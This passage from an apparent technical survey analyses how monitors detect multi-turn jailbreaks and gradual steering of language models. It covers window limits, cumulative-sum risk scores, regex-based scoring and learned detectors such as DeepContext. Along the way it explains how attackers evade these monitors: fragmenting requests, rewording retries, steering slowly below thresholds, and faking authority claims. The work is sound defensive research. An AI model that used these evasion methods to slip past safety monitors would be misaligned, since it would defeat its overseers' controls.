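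A detector that takes the highest window score passes a text only when every window in it is acceptable. The set of texts it passes therefore belongs to a simpler class, the strictly local languages. *Potential Distinguishing Characteristics of Human Aural Pattern Recognition* (Rogers and Hauser, 2007) gives a test for this class. For pieces of two words, a language is strictly local exactly when two permitted strings that share a word can always exchange what follows it. If "The dog likes the biscuit" and "Alice likes Bob" are both permitted, "The dog likes Bob" must be permitted too. For pieces of k tokens, the strings must share k − 1 consecutive tokens.

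In the conjunction proof, with windows of four tokens, the harmless streams xxxA·xxx·xxxxx and xxxx·xxx·xBxxx share their three middle tokens. Exchanging their endings gives xxxA·xxx·xBxxx, the forbidden stream, so a detector of this kind that passes both harmless streams must also pass the forbidden one. The test works in both directions, so such a detector can enforce a rule exactly when exchanging endings in this way never turns permitted strings into a forbidden one.

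Rogers and Hauser apply the test to the rule that a string of As and Bs must contain at least one B. The rule fails the test because every piece of a long string of As also occurs in some permitted string. Detectors face the same problem with rules that require something to be present, such as a rule that a user's approval must appear somewhere in the session before an agent sends a payment. A detector that looks for bad windows can't enforce this rule at any window length, because no single window shows that the approval is missing from the session. A detector with session memory can enforce it with a single flag that records whether the approval has appeared.

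The three repairs correspond to successively larger classes. A detector that stores which kinds of window have occurred can recognise every locally testable language, including the conjunction rule. If it also counts each kind up to some limit, it can recognise the locally threshold testable languages, which include the counting rule. The order rule is outside both classes, because the two streams in the table have the same windows in the same numbers, but it still needs only three states. Theorists call this series of classes the subregular hierarchy, because all of them are within the regular languages that finite automata recognise. *Aural pattern recognition experiments and the subregular hierarchy* (Rogers and Pullum, 2011) relates the hierarchy to experiments on the recognition of sound patterns.

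### Security monitors with limited history

Computer security researchers have studied the same question in terms of what a monitor remembers. An execution monitor watches the requests a program makes and stops the program before it breaks a policy. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, examined what a monitor can enforce if it stores only the set of events that have occurred. This "shallow history" omits the order of the events and how many times each one occurred.

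Several policies in real use need no more than that. The Chinese Wall policy bars a consultant who has seen one company's data from opening a competitor's. Either company's data is acceptable alone, so this is a conjunction rule. Another policy lets a program use the network, as a browser does, or read the user's files, as an editor does, but not both. Once a program has opened a network connection, the monitor treats it as a browser and refuses it the user's files. The same rule would suit an AI agent that can read private documents and message strangers.

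Fong also proved that a shallow history is not enough to enforce every policy. One such policy permits only the sequences abcd and badc, along with their beginnings. After the first two events, the shallow history is {a, b} in both cases. The monitor must allow c after "ab" and d after "ba", but it can't distinguish the two, so it must allow either event after both. It therefore accepts abdc and bacd, which the policy forbids.

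Yet a shallow history, which records the set of past events but not their order, can enforce the rule that b must not occur after a. The monitor checks the set before each event, so everything in the set came before the present event. Flags can therefore enforce the order rule if the detector checks them at every token, but not if it reads them only at the end. If each event carried its position in the sequence, the set would preserve the full order, but it would also grow with the session.

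Monitors that remember the past in different ways can miss different things. The Java virtual machine, which runs programs written in Java, can allow or refuse a request based on which subprograms are running at that moment. This lets it enforce "b must not start while a is running", which a shallow history can't. But when a subprogram finishes, its record disappears, and the monitor is in the same state as if the subprogram had never run. It therefore can't enforce "b must not start once a has run", even though a shallow history can. A session detector that cleared its state whenever the user finished a task would have the same weakness.

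Fong arranged monitors by how many histories they can tell apart, from those with no memory to those with the full history. A monitor that draws every distinction another draws, plus others, can enforce strictly more policies. In 2008, Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi continued this work with monitors that have a fixed amount of space for past events, and classified the policies these monitors can enforce.

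### The "Why 6?" problem

In a well-documented case from intrusion detection, the length of a window determined which anomalies a detector could find. In the 1990s, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues at the University of New Mexico developed a detector called stide to protect programs that run with full privileges on Unix computers. It reads system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. During training, stide slides a window over records of normal behaviour and stores every sequence it finds. In use, it marks each new window 0 if its sequence was stored and 1 if not. It then counts the mismatches among recent windows, for instance the last 20.

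The developers of stide found by experiment that it needed windows of at least six calls to find an anomaly in every record of an attack. Nobody knew why, and another group found that windows of two calls did just as well on its own data. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, explained both results with what they called a minimal foreign sequence, which never occurs in the training data although all its shorter pieces do. A window shorter than the sequence contains only familiar pieces, so stide scores it 0.

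To test this, they generated a million symbols of training data from an alphabet of eight. About 98% of the data was the sequence 1 to 8 repeated, and the rest included rare sequences. They then inserted one minimal foreign sequence, between two and nine symbols long, into each test stream and ran stide with windows of 2 to 15 symbols. Of the 112 combinations, stide missed the 28 in which the window was shorter than the inserted sequence and detected the other 84. These results match the containment condition for a window that moves one token at a time.

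The second step could not make up for a window that was too short, because every window around the inserted sequence scored 0, so the sum of their scores was also 0. Tan and Maxion therefore left this step out of their tests.

They then returned to the New Mexico data. In ten of the eleven attack records they list, the shortest minimal foreign sequence was two calls long, so windows of two would have been enough. The number six came from the remaining record, "decode 1", whose only minimal foreign sequence was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open.

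The operator can't work out the right window length from normal data, because foreign sequences occur only in the data under test. Tan and Maxion also reported early signs that an attacker could alter an attack so that all its foreign sequences were longer than the window. Longer windows will tend to produce more false alarms on harmless sequences missing from the training data, because the number of possible sequences rises steeply with length. With eight symbols, there are 64 sequences of length two and 262,144 of length six. Tan and Maxion held that a window that is too long only adds computing time, which is true if the training data contains every harmless sequence.

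The authors cautioned that nobody had shown that the attacks caused the foreign sequences, and that the six-call sequence in "decode 1" might have been normal behaviour missing from the training records. This doesn't affect the explanation of why stide needed six calls, but the alarm may not have been a real detection.

A foreign sequence is also contiguous, which makes it an easier target than A and B with any amount of text between them.

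### Two assumptions behind the limits

The proofs assume that each part looks harmless alone, which wasn't true of the sequences Tan and Maxion inserted. They built these sequences from pieces that were rare in the training data, each making up at most 0.5% of it. They ran a second detector on the same streams, one that estimates how probable each symbol is given the symbols before it and responds to rarity as well as novelty. It found every inserted sequence, even with windows shorter than the sequence. The test doesn't show how many false alarms this sensitivity to rarity would cause, because the background contained only common sequences.

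The same applies to conjunctions. If only one harmless text in 10,000 contains A, the operator can flag every text that contains it. The detector then catches every combination of A and B, at any distance, and adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. The false-positive rate on harmless texts that contain A is 100%, as expected from the proof, but the operator may accept this because such texts are so rare. The limit matters when both parts are common in ordinary use, and a sender who wants to avoid detection has good reason to choose such parts.

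The other assumption is that the model can combine the parts. If A and B are so far apart that the model fails to connect them, missing the pair does no harm. Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, have found that fragmentation works against some models. Letting the detector look further back doesn't guarantee detection, because a filter is often weaker than the model it guards and may fail to connect parts that the model can connect. The memory figures for A and B assume that the detector recognises each part when it arrives and already has a rule against the combination.

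## Can a running risk score detect gradual steering?

A running risk score can detect gradual steering if steering turns score higher on average than harmless ones and the conversation lasts long enough for the difference to show. The score combines the scores of successive turns into one number, so the detector stores very little. If the classifier scores steering and harmless turns the same, adding up more turns won't help.

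*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* defines the problem similarly. A conversation accumulates risk if the whole conversation breaks the policy, every turn scores below the per-turn threshold when judged alone, and some score that uses the history reaches its own threshold. The last condition excludes conversations whose risk no history-based score can detect.

### A small, lasting rise in risk

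Suppose a classifier gives each turn a risk score. Harmless turns average 0.1, steering turns average 0.3, and the operator blocks any turn that scores 0.5 or more. If the scores don't vary, no steering turn reaches the threshold, however long the conversation lasts.

Quality engineers have the same problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment. A chart that uses only the latest measurement works well for large, sudden changes. But it ignores the recent history that would reveal a small, lasting change, as Bourazas explains in lecture slides on quality control.

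Averaging the scores can't detect gradual steering if every turn stays below the threshold, because an average never exceeds the highest score. Twenty turns at 0.3 have the same average as one. Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation* that giving later turns more weight makes no difference, because if every turn scores s, any weighted average is also s.

A plain sum of risk scores grows when risky turns persist, but it also grows with the length of the conversation. Eight harmless turns scoring 0.1 each add up to 0.8, so an alarm set at 0.75 would go off in every harmless conversation that lasted eight turns.

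### The cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule for monitoring factory output that avoids both problems. The rule, known as the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t − k)

Here s_t is the score of turn t, S_t is the running sum after that turn, and the sum starts at 0. Each turn adds the amount by which its score exceeds an allowance, k. A score below k lowers the sum, but never below 0. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen level.

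Suppose k is 0.2 and the alarm level is 0.75. A harmless turn then lowers the sum by 0.1 and a steering turn raises it by 0.1. The sum stays at 0 through any number of harmless turns. Once steering begins, it reaches 0.7 after seven turns and 0.8 after eight, which triggers the alarm.

| Rule | 20 harmless turns | 12 harmless turns, then 8 steering turns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.1 | 0.3 |
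| Average | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Plain sum | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0.8 |

The floor at 0 prevents harmless turns from offsetting later steering turns. Without it, the 12 harmless turns would lower the sum to −1.2, and it would take 20 steering turns instead of eight to trigger the alarm.

The sum also gives an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies Page's rule to the tokens of a single prompt to detect a lasting rise in how unpredictable they are to a language model. It uses the last reset of the sum as the estimated start of the attack text. In the 20-turn example, the sum is 0 for the last time after turn 12, so a human reviewer could start reading at turn 13.

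The usual choice of k is halfway between the normal average and the average to detect, which is 0.2 here. JMP, a statistics program, uses this midpoint by default.

### How much noise the sum can tolerate

Real scores vary from turn to turn. Suppose they are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale that allows negative values. The average of n turns then has a standard error of 0.3/√n. Separating 0.3 from 0.1 by three standard errors requires 0.2 ≥ 3 × 0.3/√n, or at least 21 turns. After eight turns, the difference is only about 1.9 standard errors.

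If the scores also follow a normal distribution and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of harmless conversations, averaging the scores over eight turns catches about 33% of steering, and averaging over 21 turns catches about 77%. Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the same scores does better. A running score can accumulate weak evidence across turns, but it can't detect steering that doesn't affect the individual scores.

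Detecting steering with the cumulative sum is harder than with this average, because the sum must work when the start of the steering is unknown. With this much noise, a level of 0.75 produces one false alarm about every 36 harmless turns, according to a standard approximation. Raising the level to about 2.1 reduces that to one every 1,000 harmless turns, but detection then takes about 20 steering turns on average.

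Even these figures are probably optimistic, because scores from the same conversation are rarely independent. A classifier may score every turn of a chemistry lesson too high, and averaging can't remove an error that all the turns share. If the scores of any two turns have a correlation of 0.2, the difference between steering and harmless conversations never exceeds 1.5 standard errors, however long the conversations are.

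### Forgetting, slow pacing and resets

Some detectors use an exponentially weighted average of risk scores, which gives older turns less weight. At weight 0.2, the new average is 80% of the old average plus 20% of the latest score. Each turn's score loses a fifth of its remaining influence with every later turn, so about 11% of its original influence remains after ten more turns and about 0.1% after 30.

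This is still a session detector by definition, since no turn's influence falls to exactly zero, but in practice it has a soft window. The documentation for SAS, another statistics program, notes that charts based on exponential weights have similar properties to those based on an ordinary moving window. In the long run, their alarm limits are identical if the weights match.

Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* gives the long-run variance of the weighted average as λ/(2 − λ) times that of a single score, where λ is the weight on the newest score. For a weight of 0.2 the factor is one ninth, so the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of nine turns. Its standard error in the example is 0.1, so the difference of 0.2 can never exceed two standard errors, however long the steering continues. Reaching three standard errors would require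 a weight of about 0.09, and a turn would then keep more than a third of its influence after ten more turns.

The cumulative sum also loses evidence, because each harmless turn subtracts what a steering turn added. If harmless and steering turns alternate, the average score is 0.2, the same as k, and the sum never rises above 0.1. The operator could lower k to 0.15, but harmless turns would then lower the sum by only 0.05 each, and noise would trigger more false alarms. For any k above the harmless average, slow enough steering keeps the sum from growing.

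A new session resets the running score to 0. If the application carries a summary or saved notes into the new session, the operator should carry the score over too.

### The "Peak + Accumulation" formula

Corll designed the formula in "Peak + Accumulation" for gateways that must decide quickly without running another language model. It scores each turn by searching for regular expressions in four weighted categories:

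- phrases that plant an instruction for later (0.4)
- claims that the model has changed its role or mode (0.5)
- claims that someone in authority has given permission (0.3)
- questions that probe the model's limits (0.3)

A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. A turn that matches none scores 0. The formula then adds five terms to score the whole conversation:

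- **Peak:** the highest turn score.
- **Persistence:** 0.45 times the share of turns that match any category.
- **Diversity:** 0.15 for each matched category after the first.
- **Escalation:** 0.2 if scores rise strictly over at least three turns in a row.
- **Repetition:** 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are near copies, measured by the three-word sequences they share. Messages of fewer than 20 tokens don't count.

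The gateway blocks the request if the total, also capped at 1, reaches 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 in the same category give a total of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the gateway blocks the request. An average would have given 0.5. If only one turn in four matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is about 0.41 and the request passes.

The persistence term is the share of turns that match, so it does not accumulate, despite the formula's name. Four matching turns out of four give the same value as 20 out of 20, and harmless turns lower it. If 12 turns match nothing and the next eight each score 0.3 in one category, the conversation scores 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.48 and passes. Without any of the bonuses, about 89% of the turns must match for a conversation with a peak of 0.3 to reach 0.7.

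Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. Nine of the attacks were handwritten. To make the other 579, Corll extracted 5,529 sentences in the detector's four categories from WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts, and arranged them into conversations. The harmless set consisted of 10,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, six handwritten ones, and 60 that contained a single suspicious turn.

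The formula detected 534 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. All the false alarms came from the real conversations, often ones involving role play or creative writing. Precision was 81.5% on this test set, in which 5.5% of conversations were attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%.

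The results are sensitive to the persistence factor. When Corll raised it from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose sharply from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. This increase in recall occurs because a conversation in which every turn scores 0.3 reaches exactly 0.7 when the factor is 0.4. It therefore reflects the chosen weights and the way Corll composed the attacks. At a factor of 0.6, recall was 95.9% and the false-positive rate was 1.51%.

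Corll reports choosing the parameters on one set of conversations and testing them on another. However, the chart for the parameter search shows the same totals as the final test, 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, so it is unclear whether the final test used unseen data.

The test contains little gradual steering in the sense used here. One hundred of the composed attacks open harmlessly and then escalate, but even these contain explicit attack phrases. The formula missed 15 of them. On SafeMTData, a set of Crescendo-style conversations in deliberately innocuous language, recall was 0%. Corll left that set out of the main results because regular expressions cannot track how a topic shifts. When every turn scores 0, the peak and the persistence term are also 0.

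### When the scores contain some signal

In a follow-up paper, *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) examined when accumulation helps by applying Page's rule to agents that read untrusted material. Corll inserted several weak malicious instructions into recordings of agents at work, and the same number of harmless passages into other recordings. A language model judged the instructions while Corll's program adjusted their wording, but two different kinds of classifier scored them in the test, so the low scores were not fitted to the detector under test.

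The per-event threshold was 0.5, and k was the median score of harmless events, about 0.43. An instruction that scored below 0.43 lowered the sum, and one that scored 0.5 or more would have triggered the per-event rule anyway. Accumulation could therefore help only with scores between 0.43 and 0.5.

On tasks involving code repositories, some instructions fell in this band. Corll measured how much each insertion raised the peak of the cumulative sum, and this separated attacks from harmless insertions with an AUC of 0.708. The rise in the highest single score did not separate them (AUC 0.417). On a broader set of file, download and shopping tasks, the AUC for the cumulative sum was 0.167. The classifiers gave almost every action in this set a score of about 0.42, whether malicious or not, and none of the three remaining attacks raised the sum. Trying values of k from 0.25 to 0.5 did not help.

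These samples are far too small to estimate how well the method would work in deployment. The positive result compares four attacks, from three independent tasks, with six harmless insertions. But the failure on the broader tasks has a clear cause, which agrees with the noise calculation. Corll explains that accumulation can amplify an existing margin but cannot create one.

Hand-built scores that track the conversation's direction can also be weak. In *Stateful Guardrails*, a weighted combination of topic drift, accumulated disclosures and softening refusals had an AUC of only about 0.60 on conversations of equal length. The paper also warns about a test set in which every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one. Counting the turns gives a perfect AUC of 1.0 on that set, so even a plain sum could look excellent without detecting any steering.

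### Attacks that finish too soon

A running score needs several turns to detect steering, and many multi-turn attacks are short. Corll, summarizing earlier research, says that Crescendo succeeds against most models in fewer than five turns. With the noise in the example, steering turns would have to score 0.4 higher on average than harmless turns for the two to differ by three standard errors within five turns. Steering turns would then average 0.5, which is already the per-turn threshold.

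In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the cumulative sum on attacks of about this length. Their system scores each turn from a language model's internal activations, adds up the scores with Page's rule, and simulates possible next turns when the sum is close to the alarm level. The test conversations averaged about five turns, and the harmless ones covered the same topics as the attacks.

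When the researchers removed the cumulative sum, the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Recall also rose, from 88.7% to 93.8%, and the average warning came 1.49 turns before the model's first harmful reply instead of 1.11. In these short conversations, the sum mainly reduced false alarms, but it also made detections fewer and later. The researchers compared the two versions at only one operating point each, so we can't tell which would detect more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

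Yan and colleagues set k at the average score of harmless conversations rather than at the midpoint, so harmless turns do not steadily lower the sum. This matters little over five turns, but with k set this way in the earlier example, noise alone would raise the sum to about 2.2 on average after 100 harmless turns.

For short attacks, a better per-turn score is likely to help more than a better rule for adding scores. One option is a learned classifier that uses the earlier turns as context when scoring the latest one.

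### Steering or repeated attempts?

Some multi-turn attacks may not involve steering. Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that these attacks are roughly equivalent to trying a single-turn attack several times. According to Corll, they found that success after k attempts follows the curve A − B·e^(−ck), where A, B and c are constants (k here is unrelated to the allowance in Page's rule). The curve rises quickly at first, then levels off at A.

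Independent retries alone raise an attacker's cumulative success rate. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 20% after one attempt, 67% after five and 89% after ten. The model is no more likely to comply on the tenth attempt than on the first.

If this account is right, a detector should look for retries, such as refused requests that return in new wording and near-identical messages, and track the highest score of any single attempt. Each attempt is as easy to detect as an ordinary single-turn attack. A classifier with an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt would miss all five in a series only about 3% of the time. In practice the figure would be higher, because similar attempts tend to escape the classifier for the same reason.

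The repetition term in "Peak + Accumulation" follows this account. It is worth 0.7, enough to trigger a block by itself. It would also block someone who sent four slightly different drafts of the same harmless paragraph, and miss an attacker who thoroughly rewrote the request each time.

If an attack works by gradual steering, the useful signals are how far the topic has moved and which requests the model has already complied with. A count of retries would miss a conversation in which every message is new and the model never refuses. To test whether an attack relies on steering or on repeated attempts, researchers can send the last message of a successful attack without its history. If it succeeds just as often, the earlier turns contributed only extra attempts.

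Retrying and gradual steering probably both occur, and the user's messages alone may not show which one is under way. Retries usually follow refusals, whereas steering builds on replies in which the model complied. In the heating example, the assistant grants the guest's request all eight times, so each message moves the temperature further, even though the identical requests look like retries.

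## How do learned detectors carry a conversation's history, and how well do they work?

A running risk score reduces each turn to one number, which loses most of the turn's content. A learned detector can use more of the conversation. It can reread the whole text at every turn, update a stored state, encode each turn once and compare the encodings, or condense the conversation into a short list. Each approach has at least one strong published result, but the tests differ too much to show which is best.

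### Re-reading the conversation at every turn

The simplest way to use a conversation's history is to store its text, append each new message, and have a language model reread all of it. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built monitors of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* to detect decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful task into sub-requests that are each harmless alone.

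Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, retested nine versions of the monitors' prompt. In the simplest, the model estimates the probability that the messages so far are malicious. Some versions add a list of harm categories or eight worked examples. In another, the model makes up to five guesses at the user's goal and gives each a probability of harm, and the monitor uses the highest probability. In every version, the monitor reads the user's messages and the output of any tools, but not the assistant's replies.

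Chen and colleagues' dataset, DecomposedHarm, includes 582 harmful tasks for AI agents and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task has three to thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. In 479 of the 582, the harmful goal becomes achievable only with the last sub-request, so a monitor that did not retain the earlier ones would have little evidence of that goal.

The dataset contains only the user's side, so Pramod and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4, write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. With the plainest prompt and Gemma 4 as the monitor, recall was 94.4% at a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, though 10% would still be too many false alarms for most services. The prompts with worked examples had no usable threshold within the 10% limit, because the model gave its highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations.

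Chen and colleagues also inserted unrelated harmless sub-tasks between the harmful ones, which, according to Pramod and colleagues, made the attacks harder to recognise. In their own test, Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap with a probability of 0.5, which lengthened the average harmful conversation from 30 messages to 42. Recall fell by only one to five percentage points, depending on the prompt. A monitor that re-reads the whole conversation still has every harmful sub-task in its input, and this amount of harmless text did little to hide them.

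### The cost of re-reading

Suppose a conversation has n turns of equal length. The monitor reads one turn at the first check, two at the second and n at the last, so in total it reads

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

turns, or about n²/2. A detector that reads each turn once and carries a state forward reads n. For a conversation of seven turns, the totals are 28 and 7, a difference that many operators could afford. For 49 turns, they are 1,225 and 49.

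Caching avoids most of the repeated work. The model stores its intermediate results for the text it has already read and processes only the new turn. It must still compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work of comparison keeps growing with n², and the stored results take far more memory than the text. They are also valid only while the beginning of the text stays the same, so when a window drops its oldest turn, the model has to reread the whole window.

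The cost of running a monitor also depends on the length of its answer. Pramod and colleagues allowed 30 tokens for a bare probability and 600 for one with step-by-step reasoning. A small model can offset some of the cost. Chen and colleagues reported that their monitors still performed well on cheap models, and in the retest a similar monitor running on a two-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.94 on decomposition.

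### A state that the detector updates

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed set of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use such a network to follow a conversation. Their detector processes each message in three steps:

1. An encoder based on BERT, a small language model, turns the message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. It gives more weight to the words that matter for safety.
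2. The recurrent network combines the embedding with the old hidden state to produce a new one.
3. A classifier takes the new state and the message's embedding, and outputs a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

The classifier receives the embedding directly so it can catch a blatant single-message attack that the state might otherwise smooth away.

The recurrent network is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It updates each number h in the state by the rule

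h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_(t−1) + z_t · c_t

Here c_t is a candidate value computed from the new message and the old state, and z_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the state moves towards c_t. If z_t were always 0.2, the state would be an exponentially weighted average, and only about 1% of a turn's influence would remain after 20 more turns. A GRU computes a new z_t for each message, so it can learn to change its state very little when a message is irrelevant. If z_t were 0.05 for those 20 turns, 36% of the turn's influence would remain.

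One of the paper's examples, from a public red-teaming event, shows the effect of earlier turns. A user asked who was authorised to change the model's data, and the model answered. The user then asked "Who do you think I am?", which is harmless on its own. DeepContext scored this question at 0.541 and blocked the conversation. In the next message, the user claimed to be an administrator.

### What a fixed-size state can lose

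DeepContext's GRU has a state of 6,144 numbers, 2,048 for each of its three layers. At 16 bits per number, the state takes up about 12 kilobytes, however long the conversation is. The same space holds roughly 3,000 tokens of English text, so a conversation shorter than that would take less space as text. The advantage of the state is that the detector doesn't have to reread the conversation.

A state of this size can't preserve a long conversation exactly. At almost 17 bits per token, it could store fewer than 6,000 tokens even if it used every bit perfectly. A trained network will store much less, because it learns to keep only what helped it classify its training conversations.

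The network also keeps or discards information before it is clear what will matter later. If a user defines a name in the second turn and relies on it in the fortieth, the GRU may have overwritten the definition by then, but a monitor that re-reads the text can still find it.

Albrethsen and colleagues tested attacks with a median of seven turns and a maximum of 49. They did not break down the results by length, so the test doesn't show how long the state retains useful information.

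### How much of DeepContext's result comes from memory?

The test set had 210 multi-turn attacks, 35 from each of six sources, and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext's recall was 83% and its precision 86%, giving an F1 of 0.84. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3.5%.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | Milliseconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 83% | 86% | 19 |
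| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.67 | 60% | 76% | 4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 57% | 83% | 125 |
| GPT-5 nano with a safety prompt | 0.65 | 55% | 81% | 317 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.58 | 54% | 63% | 81 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 42% | 65% | 43 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 36% | 84% | 64 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 11% | 62% | 77 |

The figures for the cloud services and GPT-5 nano include network latency. The paper gives a second figure for Granite Guardian, 1,430 milliseconds, without explaining the difference. DeepContext is fast enough for live chat on either a large or a small GPU, and took 474 milliseconds on a CPU.

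The rival detectors received different amounts of history. The reported scores for Granite Guardian, GPT-5 nano, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard come from runs on the last five turns, where each did at least as well as on the full conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues say that cloud services often judge prompts in isolation, which would explain some of the attacks those services missed. Many of the attacks fall outside the narrow purpose of Prompt Guard 2.

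The authors attribute DeepContext's lead to its state, but their single-turn test suggests another cause. On JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts on which memory can't help, DeepContext had an F1 of 0.98 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59. That lead of 0.39 is more than twice the lead of 0.17 in the multi-turn test, so DeepContext's encoder and its 437,058 training sequences may account for much of its advantage. Measuring what the state adds would require training the same encoder on the same data without the GRU, and the authors report no such test.

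Conversation length may also have helped. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, and a GRU can easily learn to count turns.

### Encoding turns separately and comparing them

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two networks. The lower network encodes each turn separately, with a marker for whether the user or the assistant wrote it. It produces one summary vector for the turn and one vector for each token, each with 768 dimensions.

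The upper network then compares the summaries using attention, which computes how much weight each item should give to every other item. It can, for example, relate a request to a refusal ten turns earlier. It can also attend to the token vectors, so a telling phrase isn't lost if the summary of its turn omits it. A final layer gives the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

The detector accepts 24 turns of 256 tokens, or 6,144 tokens. Ordinary attention over the joined text would compare about 37.7 million pairs of tokens in each layer. Encoding the turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million comparisons per layer. The upper network adds only about 154,000 per layer, because it relates the tokens to just 25 items: the 24 turn summaries and one item for the whole conversation. Hu and colleagues give no timings, so the practical speedup is unknown.

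In a live conversation, the operator could store the encodings and run the lower network only on each new turn. The encodings would take more space than either the text or a GRU's state. The token vectors for one turn contain about 197,000 numbers, which take up nearly 400 kilobytes at 16 bits each. For 24 turns, the total is 9.4 megabytes.

The input limits also make this a window detector, even though it can reason across turns. When a conversation has more than 24 turns, the detector drops the oldest, so it can't connect two messages that are 24 or more turns apart. It also cuts off each turn after 256 tokens, about 1,000 characters, which a long pasted document will easily exceed.

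### What attention across turns adds

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 safe conversations. Its recall was 92.1%, its false-positive rate 2.8% and its F1 0.939. The strongest alternative, Claude Opus 4.7, had a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The paper reports an F1 of 0.869 for Claude, but Claude's recall and precision imply 0.840, so the detector's lead appears to be larger than reported.

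They also removed parts of the upper network to measure what each contributes:

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Attention between turn summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Attention to tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

The last version keeps the same type of lower network but replaces the upper one with an average, which ignores the order of the turns and weights them equally. Comparing turns raised recall by 16.5 percentage points and reduced false alarms. This is better evidence that cross-turn reasoning helps than DeepContext's comparison with other products, because the versions differ only in how they combine the turns.

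The plain average still performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, with slightly lower recall and fewer false alarms. This simple detector had been trained on conversations similar to those in the test, while the Claude models had only a prompt, so most of the lead over Claude probably comes from training data.

The "Concatenation" baseline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that read only the last four turns, had a recall of 36.2%. The same model had a recall of 37.0% in a setup that used whole conversations and combined three separate judgements by majority vote. It was not trained for the task in either setup. The comparison lacks a classifier trained on the same data that reads the full joined text, which is the compute-heavy method this design is meant to replace.

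Hu and colleagues' test shares sources and attack strategies with the training data, so they are too generous in describing it as out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from that data. Of the 8,182 safe test conversations, 6,665 (81%) come from four collections of ordinary chats that also supplied training data. The training data also includes the test's main attack strategies, such as gradual escalation and a single hostile turn inserted late in a harmless conversation.

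To keep copies out of the test set, the researchers excluded any test conversation that shared its first or last user message with a training conversation, or that began or ended with the same two or more turns. The result therefore shows that the detector can recognise new examples of familiar attacks, but not whether it would recognise a new type of attack. The paper doesn't report recall separately for each type.

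### Compressing the conversation into a short list

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) shortens the input instead of changing the detector. It deletes the assistant's replies and puts the user's messages in a list, with a hyphen before each one. One alternative format numbers the messages, and the other arranges them like lines of Python code. A guard model, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, then reads the list as a single prompt.

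On SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn attacks, listing the user's messages in full without the replies cut the average input by 94.6%, from 3,231 tokens to 173. Nearly all of the reduction comes from dropping the replies, which are much longer than the messages.

Kim also reports that the number of tokens needed to train on a conversation of n turns falls from order n² to order n. If each message and reply has 100 tokens, training on a ten-turn conversation takes 21,000 tokens with the full history and 1,000 with the compressed list. Of the 21,000, 10,000 go to having a language model write replies missing from the data, and 11,000 go to training the detector on the first turn, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. The compressed version trains only on the finished conversation. If the replies already existed and both versions trained only on finished conversations, the totals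 would be 2,000 and 1,000.

Training only on finished conversations is a drawback because a live service has to judge conversations still in progress. Checking the list after every message would also bring back the n²/2 scaling, since the guard model would reread all the earlier user messages each time. The text is shorter, but the number of user messages it reads grows just as fast.

Kim trained three guard models on 779 conversations and measured recall on SafeDialBench, averaging three training runs for each combination:

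| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

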